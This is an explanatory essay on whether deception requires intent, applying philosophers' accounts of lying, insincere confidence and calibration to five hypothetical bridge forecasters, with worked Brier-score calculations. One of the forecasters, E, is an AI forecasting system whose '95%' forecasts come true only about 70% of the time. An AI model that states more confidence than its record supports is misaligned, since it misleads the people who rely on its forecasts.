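# Whether deception requires intent or only a gap between stated confidence and accuracy

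## What a forecast says, and how it can go wrong

A forecast is a statement about a future event, with or without a stated probability. Doctors, engineers, stock analysts, weather services and software all make them. Many forecasts turn out wrong, and some express too much certainty. Philosophers and courts disagree about when such a forecast is deceptive. On one view, the speaker must have meant to mislead. On other views, it is enough that the speaker expressed more certainty than they felt, or than the evidence or their past accuracy justified.

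Five forecasters, A to E, each tell a client that a new bridge has a 95% chance of opening by June. The bridge does not open by then.

- A privately puts the chance at 60%.
- B believes the 95%, on the strength of one rumor.
- C believes the 95% on good evidence, and events that C calls 95% likely happen 95% of the time.
- D believes the 95% too, but events that D calls 95% likely happen only 70% of the time. Clients pay D for sounding sure.
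- E is an AI forecasting system with the same record as D. Such systems, now usually built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text), give probabilities for future events.

The clients all heard the same forecast, and nothing in its wording would have helped them tell the five apart.

### Event, belief and basis

A forecast conveys something about the event, something about what the speaker believes, and something about the speaker's grounds for believing it.

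What a forecast conveys about an event depends on its wording. Cariani, in *On Predicting*, quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that a prediction expresses either full belief in a claim about the future or a judgment of how probable the claim is. Cariani adds that "She will win, but I don't know that she will" sounds wrong, while "I predict that she will win, but I don't know that she will" sounds fine. So saying flatly that "the bridge will open by June" commits the speaker to more than saying "I predict that the bridge will open by June." A forecast of 95% leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the bridge stays shut, so disconfirmation (the later discovery that the forecast event did not happen) does not contradict it.

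Hearers may take a forecast as a promise. In the podcast episode *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, argues that the grammar of predictions is misleading, because "tomorrow it will rain" has the form of a description though there is no fact yet for it to describe. Giving a percentage removes some of that danger, but not for a client who treats "95%" as certain.

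A forecast also conveys that the speaker believes it. In *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, Benton and Turri (2013) argue that a prediction expresses an expectation, meaning that the speaker thinks the event more likely than not. Someone who says "I predict it, but I don't expect it" invites the question of why they did not predict the opposite. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) treated opinions similarly in a securities case against Omnicare. It held that a statement of opinion affirms that the speaker holds the opinion, and that the statement does not become untrue because the opinion turns out wrong. By Benton and Turri's standard, A could honestly have said "I predict that the bridge will open", since A thinks it more likely than not, so the only problem with A's forecast is the number.

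Benton and Turri hold that a speaker may predict an event only if the evidence also makes it more likely than not. They point out that "How do you know?" is often an unfair challenge to a prediction, while "Why do you think that?" is a fair one. US courts have spelled out the same idea because investors sue over projections that fail. The Ninth Circuit's *18.4 Securities—Forward-Looking Statements*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, lists three factual claims that a projection implies: that the speaker genuinely believes it, that the belief has a reasonable basis, and that the speaker knows of no undisclosed facts that seriously undermine it. Because the list does not include a claim that the event will happen, a forecast does not become a misrepresentation just because it fails.

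Judges have disagreed about how much a forecast implies about its basis. According to the Supreme Court archive Oyez's summary of his concurrence, Justice Antonin Scalia thought that a bare opinion implies only that the speaker *believes* the basis is sufficient. B, who thinks one rumor is sufficient, would meet Scalia's test but not the Ninth Circuit's.

| Forecaster | Did the event happen? | Does the speaker believe the 95%? | Is there a basis for the 95%? |
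|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No, if A's 60% reflects the evidence |
| B | No | Yes | No, only a rumor |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | Doubtful, given D's record |
| E | No | Unclear whether software believes anything | Doubtful, given E's record |

D's row is hard to classify. D may know a lot about the bridge, including the builder's schedule, the inspectors' reports and the weather. But D has no reason to think that events happen 95% of the time when D feels nearly certain of them, and D's record gives reason to think the figure is about 70%. Whether that record counts as part of D's evidence may depend on whether D has ever looked at it.

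### Confidence and accuracy

Philosophers call the strength of a person's belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili illustrates the scale with a man called Groucho, who is certain that he has a moustache (1), thinks that Bulgaria will probably beat Azerbaijan at football (0.75), and leans very slightly toward believing that there is life on other planets (0.51).

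Stated confidence is the degree of certainty a forecast expresses, in a number or in words. Marsili places "certainly" at 1, "probably" at 0.75 and "perhaps" at 0.5, but insists that only their order matters, not the exact figures. It is easier to hold a forecaster to a number than to a word.

Stated confidence is insincere when it differs from the speaker's own credence, as A's does by 0.35. It is unsupported when it is higher than the speaker's evidence justifies, whether or not the speaker believes it. B's confidence is sincere but unsupported. Marsili similarly distinguishes psychological certainty, which depends only on how convinced someone is, from epistemic certainty, which depends on how solid the reasons are.

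Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It is a property of a series of forecasts, not of a single forecast. In a table from Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition*, nine of twelve events forecast at 75% happened, which is a perfect match. Seven of eight events forecast at 100% happened, so those forecasts were a little too sure. Overconfidence is poor calibration in which events given a high probability happen less often than stated. D and E are badly overconfident. About thirty of every hundred events they call 95% likely don't happen, compared with about five for C.

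A common way to turn such a record into a single figure comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. In the form now usual, the Brier score of one forecast is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's own formula added up the squared distances for both "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2.) For the bridge the sum is

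(0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025,

close to the worst possible score of 1. Had the bridge opened, the score would have been (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. All five forecasters get 0.9025, the careful C and the insincere A alike, because the score takes no account of belief or evidence. Only over many forecasts do they separate. On events called 95% likely, C averages 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025, or about 0.05. D averages about 0.27, and would have done better, at 0.21, by saying "70%" each time.

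Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they thought. Kolassa explains that squaring the errors achieves this, because with plain distances a forecaster would gain by always answering 0 or 1. With squares, A can expect the best score by stating the 60% that A believes. Brier wrote that a weather forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself." That holds when someone scores the forecasts, but D's clients don't, and they pay more for a confident tone, so D's overconfidence can fool both them and D.

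### Lying, misleading and deceiving

These three words overlap in ordinary speech, but philosophers separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie: a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement can be true, and the lie can fail to deceive. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who believes his comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his guards that the comrade is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving the guards about the hiding place.

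Deception, by contrast, has to succeed, but it does not require a lie. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers truthfully that the ex has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. If the boyfriend concludes that she has not seen her ex, she has deceived him. Many philosophers include intent in the definition of deception. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, for example, describes it as, roughly, intentionally causing false beliefs. These philosophers use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Someone who wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday, and tells a friend so, has misled the friend. Whether that is also deception is disputed.

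These definitions fit forecasts imperfectly, because a client who hears "95%" may form a credence but no outright belief. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020) discuss a weatherman who knows that the chance of sun is 70%. They note that if he announced a 50% chance, he would be lying in the traditional sense, since he does not believe that figure. A has also lied in this sense about the bridge, if A wanted the client to believe the number. The example does not specify A's motives. A may be trying to sell land next to the bridge. Or A's employer may demand optimistic figures, and the client may know this and discount them. The 95% would still be insincere, but A need not intend to deceive.

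Trpin and colleagues also describe the philosopher Sam Krauss's measure of the harm, which is how far the hearer's credence ends up from the one the speaker considers right. Suppose A's client starts at 0.5, trusts A, and moves to 0.95. A thinks the right figure is 0.6, so the client's error, by A's own estimate, has grown from 0.1 to 0.35. C's client makes the same move but ends at the credence C thinks the evidence supports. Measured against what happened, though, C's client is also worse off, having become nearly sure of something false. Whether C misled the client therefore depends on whether we judge by the outcome or by the evidence available at the time.

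### Five candidate answers

Whether a forecast misled someone, whether it was deceptive, and whether anyone is to blame are separate questions. A person can mislead others without being to blame if the cause was an honest mistake that nobody could have avoided. There are five competing answers to what makes a forecast deceptive.

The most demanding answer requires the speaker to intend to cause a belief or credence that the speaker thinks is wrong. Of the five forecasters, only A is a clear suspect, and whether A was deceptive depends on a motive we aren't given. Someone who finds this answer too lenient on speakers can drop the motive and require only insincere confidence. A then counts as deceptive whatever the reason for saying 95%, while B, C and D do not, because they believed what they said.

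Another answer is that a forecast goes wrong when the forecaster lacks grounds for the stated confidence. A forecaster who states 95% invites the client to rely on evidence that supports 95%, and B, however sincere, had no such evidence. If a forecaster's record is part of the evidence, D and E are suspect too.

Functional deception is misleading that persists because it misleads or because it benefits the sender, whether or not the sender intends it. D's business fits this description. Véliz, in the conversation with McBrien and colleagues, calls prophets "merchants of predictions" and says that public predictions are often a kind of marketing. As long as clients pay for certainty, D's overconfidence earns money whether or not D notices it. E might also fit if customers chose it because it sounded sure.

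The least demanding answer is that inaccuracy alone makes a forecast deceptive. If a single outcome determines accuracy, all five forecasters deceived their clients, including C. If the long-run record determines it, D and E deceived their clients, C did not, and A and B can't be judged until someone counts how their other forecasts turned out.

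## The intent to deceive

Most philosophers who write about deception give the most demanding of these answers, that it requires intent. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, follows "the vast majority of thinkers" in treating intention as necessary. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about the details, which affect whether some of the bridge cases count as deception.

### The definitions

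The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Carson's definition also includes intentionally causing someone to keep such a belief. Under his definition, a builder who covers the cracks in a bridge can deceive an inspector who already thinks it is sound, if seeing the cracks would have changed the inspector's mind.

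James Edwin Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, adds that the deceiver must bring about evidence and the victim must hold the false belief because of that evidence. In his view, a surgeon who operates on Ben's brain so that he wakes up believing in English vampires has not deceived him, but an author who convinces him with a book of fake proofs has. Carson allows for definitions without this condition. Mahon conceded that the brain operation might count as deception in his review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

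Cohen would narrow the definition further. He imagines a drug company that makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers wrongly conclude that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, as the company intended. Cohen calls this manipulation but not deception, because a color isn't a claim that could be true or false. He does count it as deception when someone packs a suitcase in plain view to make others expect a journey, because that gesture has a conventional meaning. A forecaster's confident tone seems closer to the suitcase than to the pill, because listeners conventionally take it to mean that the forecaster is sure.

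The widest definition of deceiving comes from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 paper "The intent to deceive" and, despite the title, does not require intent. By their definition, a person deceives by causing someone to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss out on a true one. Allowing any of these to happen also counts, which makes eight forms. Someone who hides a newspaper so that a friend won't read about an earthquake has therefore deceived the friend. Mahon replies that the friend is ignorant but not mistaken, and that keeping someone ignorant is not the same as deceiving them.

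Carson and Mahon disagree about speakers who have no opinion on whether their claims are true. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Michael has deceived her under a looser wording that Carson offers, in which the speaker need only lack the belief that the claim is true. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Mahon says that Michael may only have misled her about the bridge, though he may have deceived her about his own beliefs.

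A's forecast raises a similar problem, because A also expects the bridge to open. If the client simply comes to believe that it will open, A has not deceived the client about that under Carson's stricter wording. A instead disbelieves that the chance is 95%, or that A's evidence is that strong.

Carson discusses a case much like this, in which a speaker fully believes a claim but knows of serious reasons to doubt it. On a solemn occasion, the speaker asserts it anyway, intending the audience to think the evidence is strong and unambiguous. Carson and Mahon both count this as attempted deception. The false belief is about the evidence, so it would be false even if the claim turned out true. Likewise, A's client would have a false belief about A's evidence even if the bridge had opened on time.

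Deceiving, unlike lying, requires somebody to believe the speaker. Until then, the speaker has only attempted to deceive. If A's client no longer trusts A's forecasts and ignores this one, A may have lied but has not deceived anyone.

### The argument for requiring intent

The main argument for the intent requirement has three premises.

1. Nobody deceives by accident or by mistake.
2. People do cause false beliefs by accident and by mistake, so something must separate deceiving from merely causing a false belief.
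3. What separates them is the intent to cause the false belief.

It follows that there is no deception without intent.

An example from the encyclopedia supports the first two premises. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, the author of the Narnia books. She has misled him by accident, and many philosophers would not call that deception. The third premise is the disputed one. Someone can agree that deception is never accidental and still think that something other than intent explains why.

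The philosopher Alfred Mele described a much-discussed test case in which he told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele believed this, but the keys were somewhere else. On the intent account, he made an honest mistake and did not deceive his son.

Mele himself disagrees. He argues that in "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", the word "deceived" means "mistaken", and that the active verb has a matching sense, which the Oxford English Dictionary gives as "to cause to believe what is false". A person can do that without intending to, and even while believing the falsehood, so Mele concludes that he deceived his son unintentionally. This amounts to rejecting the first premise.

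The philosopher Vladimir Krstić replies that Mele's conclusion doesn't follow. He grants that "deceived" can mean "mistaken" and that people cause false beliefs without intending to. But the conclusion would follow only if "deceiving" and "causing to believe what is false" were the same thing. Krstić argues that they are not, because false beliefs also come from misperceiving, miscalculating and judging badly, and none of those is deceiving.

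Mele's sense of the word is too broad to help with forecasts, though he could answer that the dictionary lists it and that people who use it aren't misusing English. According to the encyclopedia, that sense would make a white object deceptive whenever the object looks red under a certain light. It would also make C a deceiver about one time in twenty, when a client takes "95%" to mean yes and the event doesn't happen.

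Krstić's reply defends the first premise and leaves the third open. Mele's lack of intent would explain why he didn't deceive his son, but so would the fact that he gained nothing from the error, or that sincerely telling people what one believes does not usually work by misleading them. Krstić's own theory replaces intent with the function of the behavior. Carelessness is a less promising substitute. B carelessly relied on one rumor that could have been checked, but this was still a mistake. Anyone who accepts the first premise can say that B misled the client and is to blame for it, without saying that B deceived anyone.

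### Aiming to mislead and expecting to mislead

A speaker can foresee that hearers will form a false belief without wanting them to. Criminal lawyers have long argued about whether such foresight counts as intention. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff discusses the case of Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his friends. The explosion killed twelve people living nearby, and Barrett was convicted of murder. Duff's test is whether the action would have failed if the effect had not occurred. Barrett wanted a hole in the wall, and his plan would have gone just as well if nobody had died. By this test he did not intend the deaths, even if he was sure they would happen.

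Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, used a wider notion of intention. He called an effect directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person only thought it likely to follow. Chisholm reached a similar result with the example of a hunter who shoots at a stag, knowing that the shot will also kill the king. Chisholm argued that the hunter intends to bring about both deaths together, so the king's death is at least part of what he intends.

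Suppose a forecaster thinks the bridge has a 75% chance of opening and says it is "likely" to open. The word is accurate, but the forecaster knows that clients read "likely" as "certain". If the forecaster only wants to inform them, a client who understood the word correctly would not frustrate that aim, so by Duff's test the forecaster does not intend to mislead anyone. But if the forecaster earns a commission on leases near the bridge, and only clients who feel certain will sign, the plan depends on the misreading and the forecaster does intend it. For Bentham, the misreading is at least obliquely intentional in both cases.

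Duff takes a middle position. He thinks that people do not intend the side effects they foresee, but that they intentionally bring about those that gave them a reason not to act. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn leaves marks in the snow, but it would be odd to say that they marked it intentionally unless there was some reason to leave it untouched. The false certainty a client would take from the word "likely" is a reason not to say only that. So by Duff's account, a forecaster who only wants to inform clients still misleads them intentionally, and owes them an explanation, even though she does not intend to mislead them.

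Carson's and Mahon's definitions both speak of "intentionally" causing a false belief, so what counts as deception depends on how broadly one reads that word. Carson seems to read it narrowly. He describes a witness who gives false testimony because the defendant might otherwise kill him, and he calls any resulting deception an unintended "side effect". But the argument for requiring intent supports a broader reading. It was meant to separate deception from accidents and mistakes, and a misunderstanding that the speaker fully expected is neither. A defender of the third premise must therefore either count foreseen misleading as intentional or admit that some misleading is neither accidental nor deceptive.

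The broader reading requires a standard for how strongly the speaker must expect the misunderstanding. Bentham's "likely" may be too weak, since almost any public forecast is likely to mislead somebody. Yet Duff reports that Lord Cross, a judge in an English murder case, thought ordinary people might count even "probable" consequences as intended.

The speaker's efforts to prevent the misunderstanding also matter. A surgeon performs an operation that will probably kill the patient but is his only chance of survival. If he dies, Duff argues, she has not killed him intentionally, because she was trying to prevent his death. A forecaster is in a similar position if he says "75%, so one time in four it will stay shut" and some clients still misunderstand him. A forecaster who knows that a number would clear up the confusion but says only "likely" has a much weaker excuse.

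Philosophers have applied the notion of oblique intention to lying. Krstić (2023), in *Lying*, argues that many lies that seem to lack an intent to deceive involve an oblique one. One of his examples comes from the film *Yes Man*. Carl has committed to saying yes to everything, and his girlfriend, who doesn't know this, asks him to move in with her. He says yes because of his rule, though he knows she will misunderstand his reasons. Krstić counts this as deception. Sneddon (2024), in *Lying and oblique intention*, rejects both Krstić's treatment of such cases and the notion of oblique intention itself.

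Ordinary usage can't settle the matter, because people's views about whether an effect was intentional depend partly on whether they like it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked people about a company chairman who starts a program for profit and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the program harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. Clients who lose money on a forecast may likewise be quick to say the forecaster misled them intentionally. If they say so because they already blame the forecaster, their judgment isn't an independent reason for blame.

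### Lies that deceive nobody

Philosophers also disagree about whether *lying* requires an intent to deceive. In one of Carson's examples, a student tells a college dean that he did not cheat on an exam. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, but the dean punishes only students who confess. The student isn't trying to make the dean believe him. Philosophers call such undisguised falsehoods bald-faced lies. If they are real lies, lying does not require an intent to deceive.

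Krstić (2021), in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, describes two common replies from defenders of the intent requirement. One is that the speaker does intend to deceive. A gambler whose wife has found his betting tickets may deny gambling, hoping to make her slightly less sure. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Don't be deceived*, suggest that bald-faced liars are trying to deceive the institutions that their hearers represent. On that account, the student would be trying to deceive the college, whose rules depend on what he says for the record.

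The other reply is that a bald-faced lie isn't a lie, because the speaker isn't asserting anything. Krstić (2025), in *On the connection between lying, asserting, and intending to cause beliefs*, sets out the reasoning. To assert a claim is to intend to give the hearer a reason to believe it. Liars must assert what they believe to be false, so they must intend their hearers to believe something they think is false. Harris, who defends a similar account of assertion, adds that it is irrational to intend something you think is impossible. If the gambler is certain that his wife knows everything, he can't rationally intend to convince her, so on this account he hasn't asserted anything.

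Krstić designed a different kind of case to avoid both replies. A murderer is hiding in Pinocchio's house, within earshot, when the police knock. Pinocchio says that the man is definitely not there, knowing that his nose will grow and that the police will understand why, though the murderer won't. He says something false in order to tell the police the truth. The police don't know the answer beforehand, and Pinocchio has no wish to deceive them. He may still be trying to deceive the murderer about what he is doing, so in a later version Krstić puts the murderer somewhere else. The speaker in that version is a bar owner called Artie, who relies on a blush instead of a growing nose.

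Researchers have also tested what people count as a lie. Rutschmann and Wiegmann (2017), who ran two experiments, side with those who think that lying does not require an intent to deceive. They introduced "indifferent lies", whose speakers don't care whether anyone believes them, but Krstić disputes their interpretation of these lies. In three studies, Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024) compared explanations that the speaker knew to be false with otherwise identical ones that were also meant to deceive. Participants distinguished between the two, which suggests that intent does have something to do with lying.

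In a related experiment, *Lying with deceptive implicatures* (Wiegmann, 2023) asked 222 native English speakers whether someone who implies something false without stating it is lying. Participants were significantly more likely to say yes when the scenario made both the intent to deceive and the implied falsehood explicit. Because the wording changed both together, the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from intent alone. In two studies by Handley-Miner and colleagues (2023), the source's intentions affected whether the 1,181 participants classified factual claims as true, even though they were also shown the correct facts.

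These experiments show how people use the words "lie" and "true", but not whether *deception* requires intent, because a bald-faced lie leaves its hearer with no false belief and so deceives nobody by any of the definitions above. For example, if a spokesman announces a 95% chance that a bridge will open in June to engineers who all know that half of it is missing, he may have lied to them but he hasn't deceived them.

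### Verdicts on the five forecasters

Whether A intends to deceive depends on A's motive and on what A expects the client to do with the number. If A is trying to sell land by the bridge, A intends to deceive, and succeeds if the client believes the figure. If A is only obeying an employer but expects the client to believe the number, A has only an oblique intent to deceive. If A says 95% to a client who always discounts A's forecasts, so that the client will settle on about 60%, A does not intend to deceive the client about the bridge. The encyclopedia describes similar speakers, who say something untrue to a distrustful hearer so that the hearer will believe the truth.

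B did not deceive the client. B believed the rumor, as Mele believed the keys were on the desk, and passed on a mistake. C, who reported a well-supported credence, did not deceive anyone either. But by Chisholm and Feehan's definition, B and C both deceived any client who came to believe outright that the bridge would open, so their definition is too broad for forecasts, just as Mele's is.

D profits from sounding sure but believes the 95%. D thinks a client who accepts that figure ends up with the right credence, so D doesn't intend to mislead anyone about the bridge. D might still deceive clients about D's record. Carson discusses a tax adviser who knows of an exemption and doesn't mention it, although her client expects her to. He calls this deception because she intentionally lets the client believe that there is no way to save more. Mahon doubts that the client's expectation proves the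 adviser intends to deceive. By Carson's reasoning, D would be deceiving clients about the record if D knew that only 70% of such forecasts come true and said nothing to clients who assume a better record. This wouldn't apply if D had never checked the record, because D would have no knowledge of it to withhold.

E can deceive in this sense only if software can have intentions, but the people who sell E certainly can deceive. According to the encyclopedia, a person can lie to others through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a bank's cash dispenser. A seller who knows E's record and uses E's "95%" to make customers overconfident intends to deceive them, whether or not E intends anything.

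## Insincere confidence: stating more certainty than one has

Under the traditional definition, liars believe that what they say is false. This definition is hard to apply to A, who thinks the bridge will probably open but exaggerates the probability. A's case raises the questions of how much disbelief a lie requires and whether stating a belief too strongly can be a lie.

### How much disbelief a lie requires

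Marsili discusses a political leader, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George is certain that it has none, he is plainly lying. If he is 75% confident that it does, he has stated a real belief too strongly. Marsili thinks this may mislead the journalist but isn't a lie.

The cases in between are harder. Suppose George's credence that there are weapons is 0.25, so he thinks there are probably none. Most people would call his statement a lie, yet he doesn't fully believe it is false. One could broaden "believes it false" to include him, but would then have to say how low a credence must be to count.

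Carson has proposed two replacements. The stricter one requires the speaker to believe that the statement is at least probably false. By that standard, George is lying at 0.25. But if "probably" means about 0.75, he isn't lying at 0.4, and there seems to be no reason to draw the line between those figures. The looser one requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement. It covers George at 0.4, but also people who have no opinion on the matter. In the earlier *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, Marsili (2014) objected that it may even cover speakers who think their statement is probably true, since that can fall short of believing it.

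Marsili's own condition is that the speaker is more confident the statement is false than true. The table applies the four conditions to George.

| George's credence that Iraq has the weapons | Believes it false | Believes it at least probably false | Does not believe it true | Thinks it more likely false than true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lie | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| 0.25 | Not a lie | Lie | Lie | Lie |
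| 0.4 | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie | Lie |
| 0.5, or no opinion | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie | Not a lie |
| 0.75 | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie, unless 0.75 is enough for belief | Not a lie |

Marsili's line at 0.5 needn't be sharp. In a later survey, *Lying and Insincerity* (2025), Marsili suggests that lying may have a fuzzy boundary, so that the surer speakers are that their statement is false, the more clearly they are lying.

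People with no opinion are the usual examples of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech that is indifferent to the truth. Marsili imagines a politician, Nick, who doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for but tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. Nick wants to seem informed and hasn't considered whether the statement is true. By Marsili's condition he is not lying, though he is misleading the journalist about what he knows. A forecaster who says "95%" because it sounds good, without having thought about the bridge, is doing the same thing. Webber (2013) argues in *Liar!* that we have good reason to condemn such assertions less harshly than lies but more harshly than merely misleading statements, because each damages a speaker's credibility in a different way.

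### "Perhaps" and "certainly"

So far George has made a flat statement, but speakers often add how sure they are. Suppose George's credence is 0.75 and he says either "Certainly Iraq has weapons of mass destruction" or "Perhaps Iraq has weapons of mass destruction." On Marsili's scale, "certainly" is 1 and "perhaps" is 0.5, so both statements are off by 0.25. Yet "certainly" seems more dishonest, since "perhaps" sounds like he is being careful not to say more than he knows.

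Marsili explains the difference by noting that these words express how confident the speaker is and also set how firmly the speaker vouches for the claim. Saying "certainly" makes a stronger commitment, which is more serious to break, while saying "perhaps" makes a weaker one, sometimes too weak to count as an assertion. "Perhaps tomorrow I will buy you an elephant" is not a promise. In an example from Marsili's earlier paper, Pablo is sure that it isn't raining in Madrid but tells Carmen that maybe it is. If she complains later, he can reply that he only raised a possibility. Marsili concludes that Pablo misled her but did not lie.

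However, committing strongly to a sincere statement can't make it a lie. Suppose Pablo has no idea whether it is raining in Madrid and says "It is definitely raining in Madrid." He has vouched for the claim without grounds, but he doesn't think it more likely false than true. Marsili classifies this as bullshit or guessing.

Pablo's sentence can also be read with "definitely" as part of what he claims. On that reading, he is saying something like "there is conclusive evidence that it is raining", which he doesn't believe, so he is lying. Marsili rejects this as the normal reading, because anyone who said "certainly" when they were only 90% sure would be lying. But Marsili accepts that people sometimes use such words to make a claim about how certain something is, and that the ordinary test for lying then applies to that claim.

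### Whether "95%" is a lie

Whether A has lied depends on which reading is right. If "95%" works as "certainly" normally does, A has vouched too firmly for the claim that the bridge will open, but has not lied, because A thinks the claim is more likely true than false. If the number is part of the claim, A has said that the chance is 95%. A thinks that is false, so A has lied, even by Marsili's condition.

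The second reading suits numbers better. A client can dispute the 95%, check it against another forecaster's figure, or ask how A calculated it, as they could with an estimate of the bridge's cost. Trpin and colleagues rely on this reading when they call their weatherman's 50% forecast a lie. In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) argue that credences are beliefs about how probable the evidence makes something. If so, A's credence of 0.6 is a belief that the evidence makes the opening 60% probable, and the 95% forecast contradicts that belief.

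A forecaster who privately thinks 94% and says "95%" need not be lying too, because people round numbers and a statement can be close enough to the truth. Marsili discusses a similar problem with vague words. Mickey wants Daisy to go out with Donald, so he tells her that Donald is not bald, although he thinks Donald nearly is. Mickey is lying, since he thinks his statement is much closer to false than to true. He would not be lying if he thought it almost entirely true. The forecaster at 94%, unlike A, believes that what he said is almost entirely true.

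Whether A has lied can depend on the wording. A may deceive the client without lying by saying "The bridge will certainly open", but saying "There is a 95% chance" is probably a lie as well.

### Krauss's alternative: expecting the hearer to end up worse off

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, would judge speakers by the harm they expect to do to their hearers. People with inaccurate credences tend to make decisions that don't get them what they want, and Krauss blames liars for imposing this risk on people who trust them. Someone who says it won't rain when they are only 60% confident that it will imposes the same kind of risk as someone who says so when sure of rain, but less of it. Krauss compares the traditional definition of lying to a definition of theft that covers only property worth at least $100, which would exclude taking $40 for no clear reason.

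Krauss therefore replaces the requirement that liars believe their statement is false with the requirement that they expect it to make the credence of hearers who trust it less accurate. Krauss calls this expected loss "expected epistemic damage". It depends on what the speaker believes, so someone who says something true while believing it false still expects to do damage.

Krauss uses this idea against Marsili's condition. Suppose a speaker has a credence of 0.51 in some claim and knows that the hearer's is 0.5. The speaker asserts the claim without qualification. The hearer assumes that the speaker is much more confident and raises their own credence to 0.8. By Marsili's condition the speaker has not lied, because 0.51 is more than half. Krauss replies that the speaker is to blame for exactly the same reason as a liar.

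The Brier score can put a figure on the damage, although Krauss's argument does not depend on that particular score. If the speaker's credence is *c* and the hearer's is *h*, the speaker expects the hearer's score to be

*c*(1 − *h*)² + (1 − *c*)*h*².

Before the statement, this is 0.25. Afterwards it is 0.51 × 0.04 + 0.49 × 0.64, or about 0.33. Lower scores are better, so the speaker expects the statement to leave the hearer worse off.

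The same calculation works for A, whose credence is 0.6. If A's client moves from 0.5 to 0.95, the expected score rises from 0.25 to 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.36.

Rearranging the formula gives a simple rule. The expected score equals

(*h* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

Nothing the hearer comes to think can change the second term, because it contains only the speaker's credence. The first term is the squared distance between the two credences. The speaker therefore expects harm exactly when the hearer ends up further from the speaker's credence than before. A's client starts 0.1 below A's credence, so A expects harm if the client ends up more than 0.1 above it, beyond 0.7. (Other scoring rules move this line slightly. A logarithmic score puts it just under 0.7.)

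The rule assumes that speakers expect their own credences to be more accurate than any others they might adopt. Most philosophers who work on the subject think rational people do, since anyone who expected a different credence to be more accurate should switch to it.

By Krauss's condition, B, C and D did not lie. They all believe the 95% figure, so they expect the client's score to improve from 0.25 to about 0.05 when the client moves from 0.5 to 0.95. More surprisingly, mild exaggeration isn't lying under this condition either. If A said "68%" and the client accepted it, A would expect the client to score about 0.246, slightly better than 0.25. The honest figure of 60% would have been better still, at 0.24.

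### Objections to Krauss

In *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, Benton (2018) gives three counterexamples. In the first, a speaker is certain that a claim is true, knows that the hearer is certain it is false, and tells the hearer that it is false. This is surely a lie, but the speaker doesn't expect it to make the hearer's credence less accurate, because that credence is already as inaccurate as it can be.

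The second case differs only in that the hearer has a credence of 0.1 in the true claim, and the speaker expects the statement to lower it slightly. This creates some expected damage, so the statement can count as a lie. Benton objects that such a small difference in the hearer's mind shouldn't decide whether the speaker lied.

In the third case, both people have a credence of 0.8 in a claim. The speaker asserts it, expecting the hearer to become slightly more confident. That would move the hearer away from the speaker's credence, so the speaker expects damage despite trying to tell the truth. Krauss explains the blame for lying by the expected damage, though without saying that every statement of this kind is a lie. Benton points out that the truthful speaker could then be as much to blame as the liar in the second case.

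This last objection is weaker when the effect is small. If the hearer moves from 0.8 to 0.82, the expected Brier score rises by only 0.0004, so Krauss could reply that the truthful speaker is hardly to blame. To raise the score as much as a liar who lowers the hearer's credence from 0.1 to 0.09, the truthful speaker would have to push the hearer from 0.8 to about 0.93. Someone who foresees that much exaggeration does seem to be at fault, though probably not for lying.

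Krauss's measure also fails to explain why "certainly" seems worse than "perhaps". Suppose George has a credence of 0.75 and the journalist starts at 0.5. If George says "certainly" and the journalist moves to 1, the journalist ends up as far from George's credence as before, so by Krauss's measure George expects no damage. Yet he has claimed to be certain when he is not, and the journalist has good reason to feel wronged.

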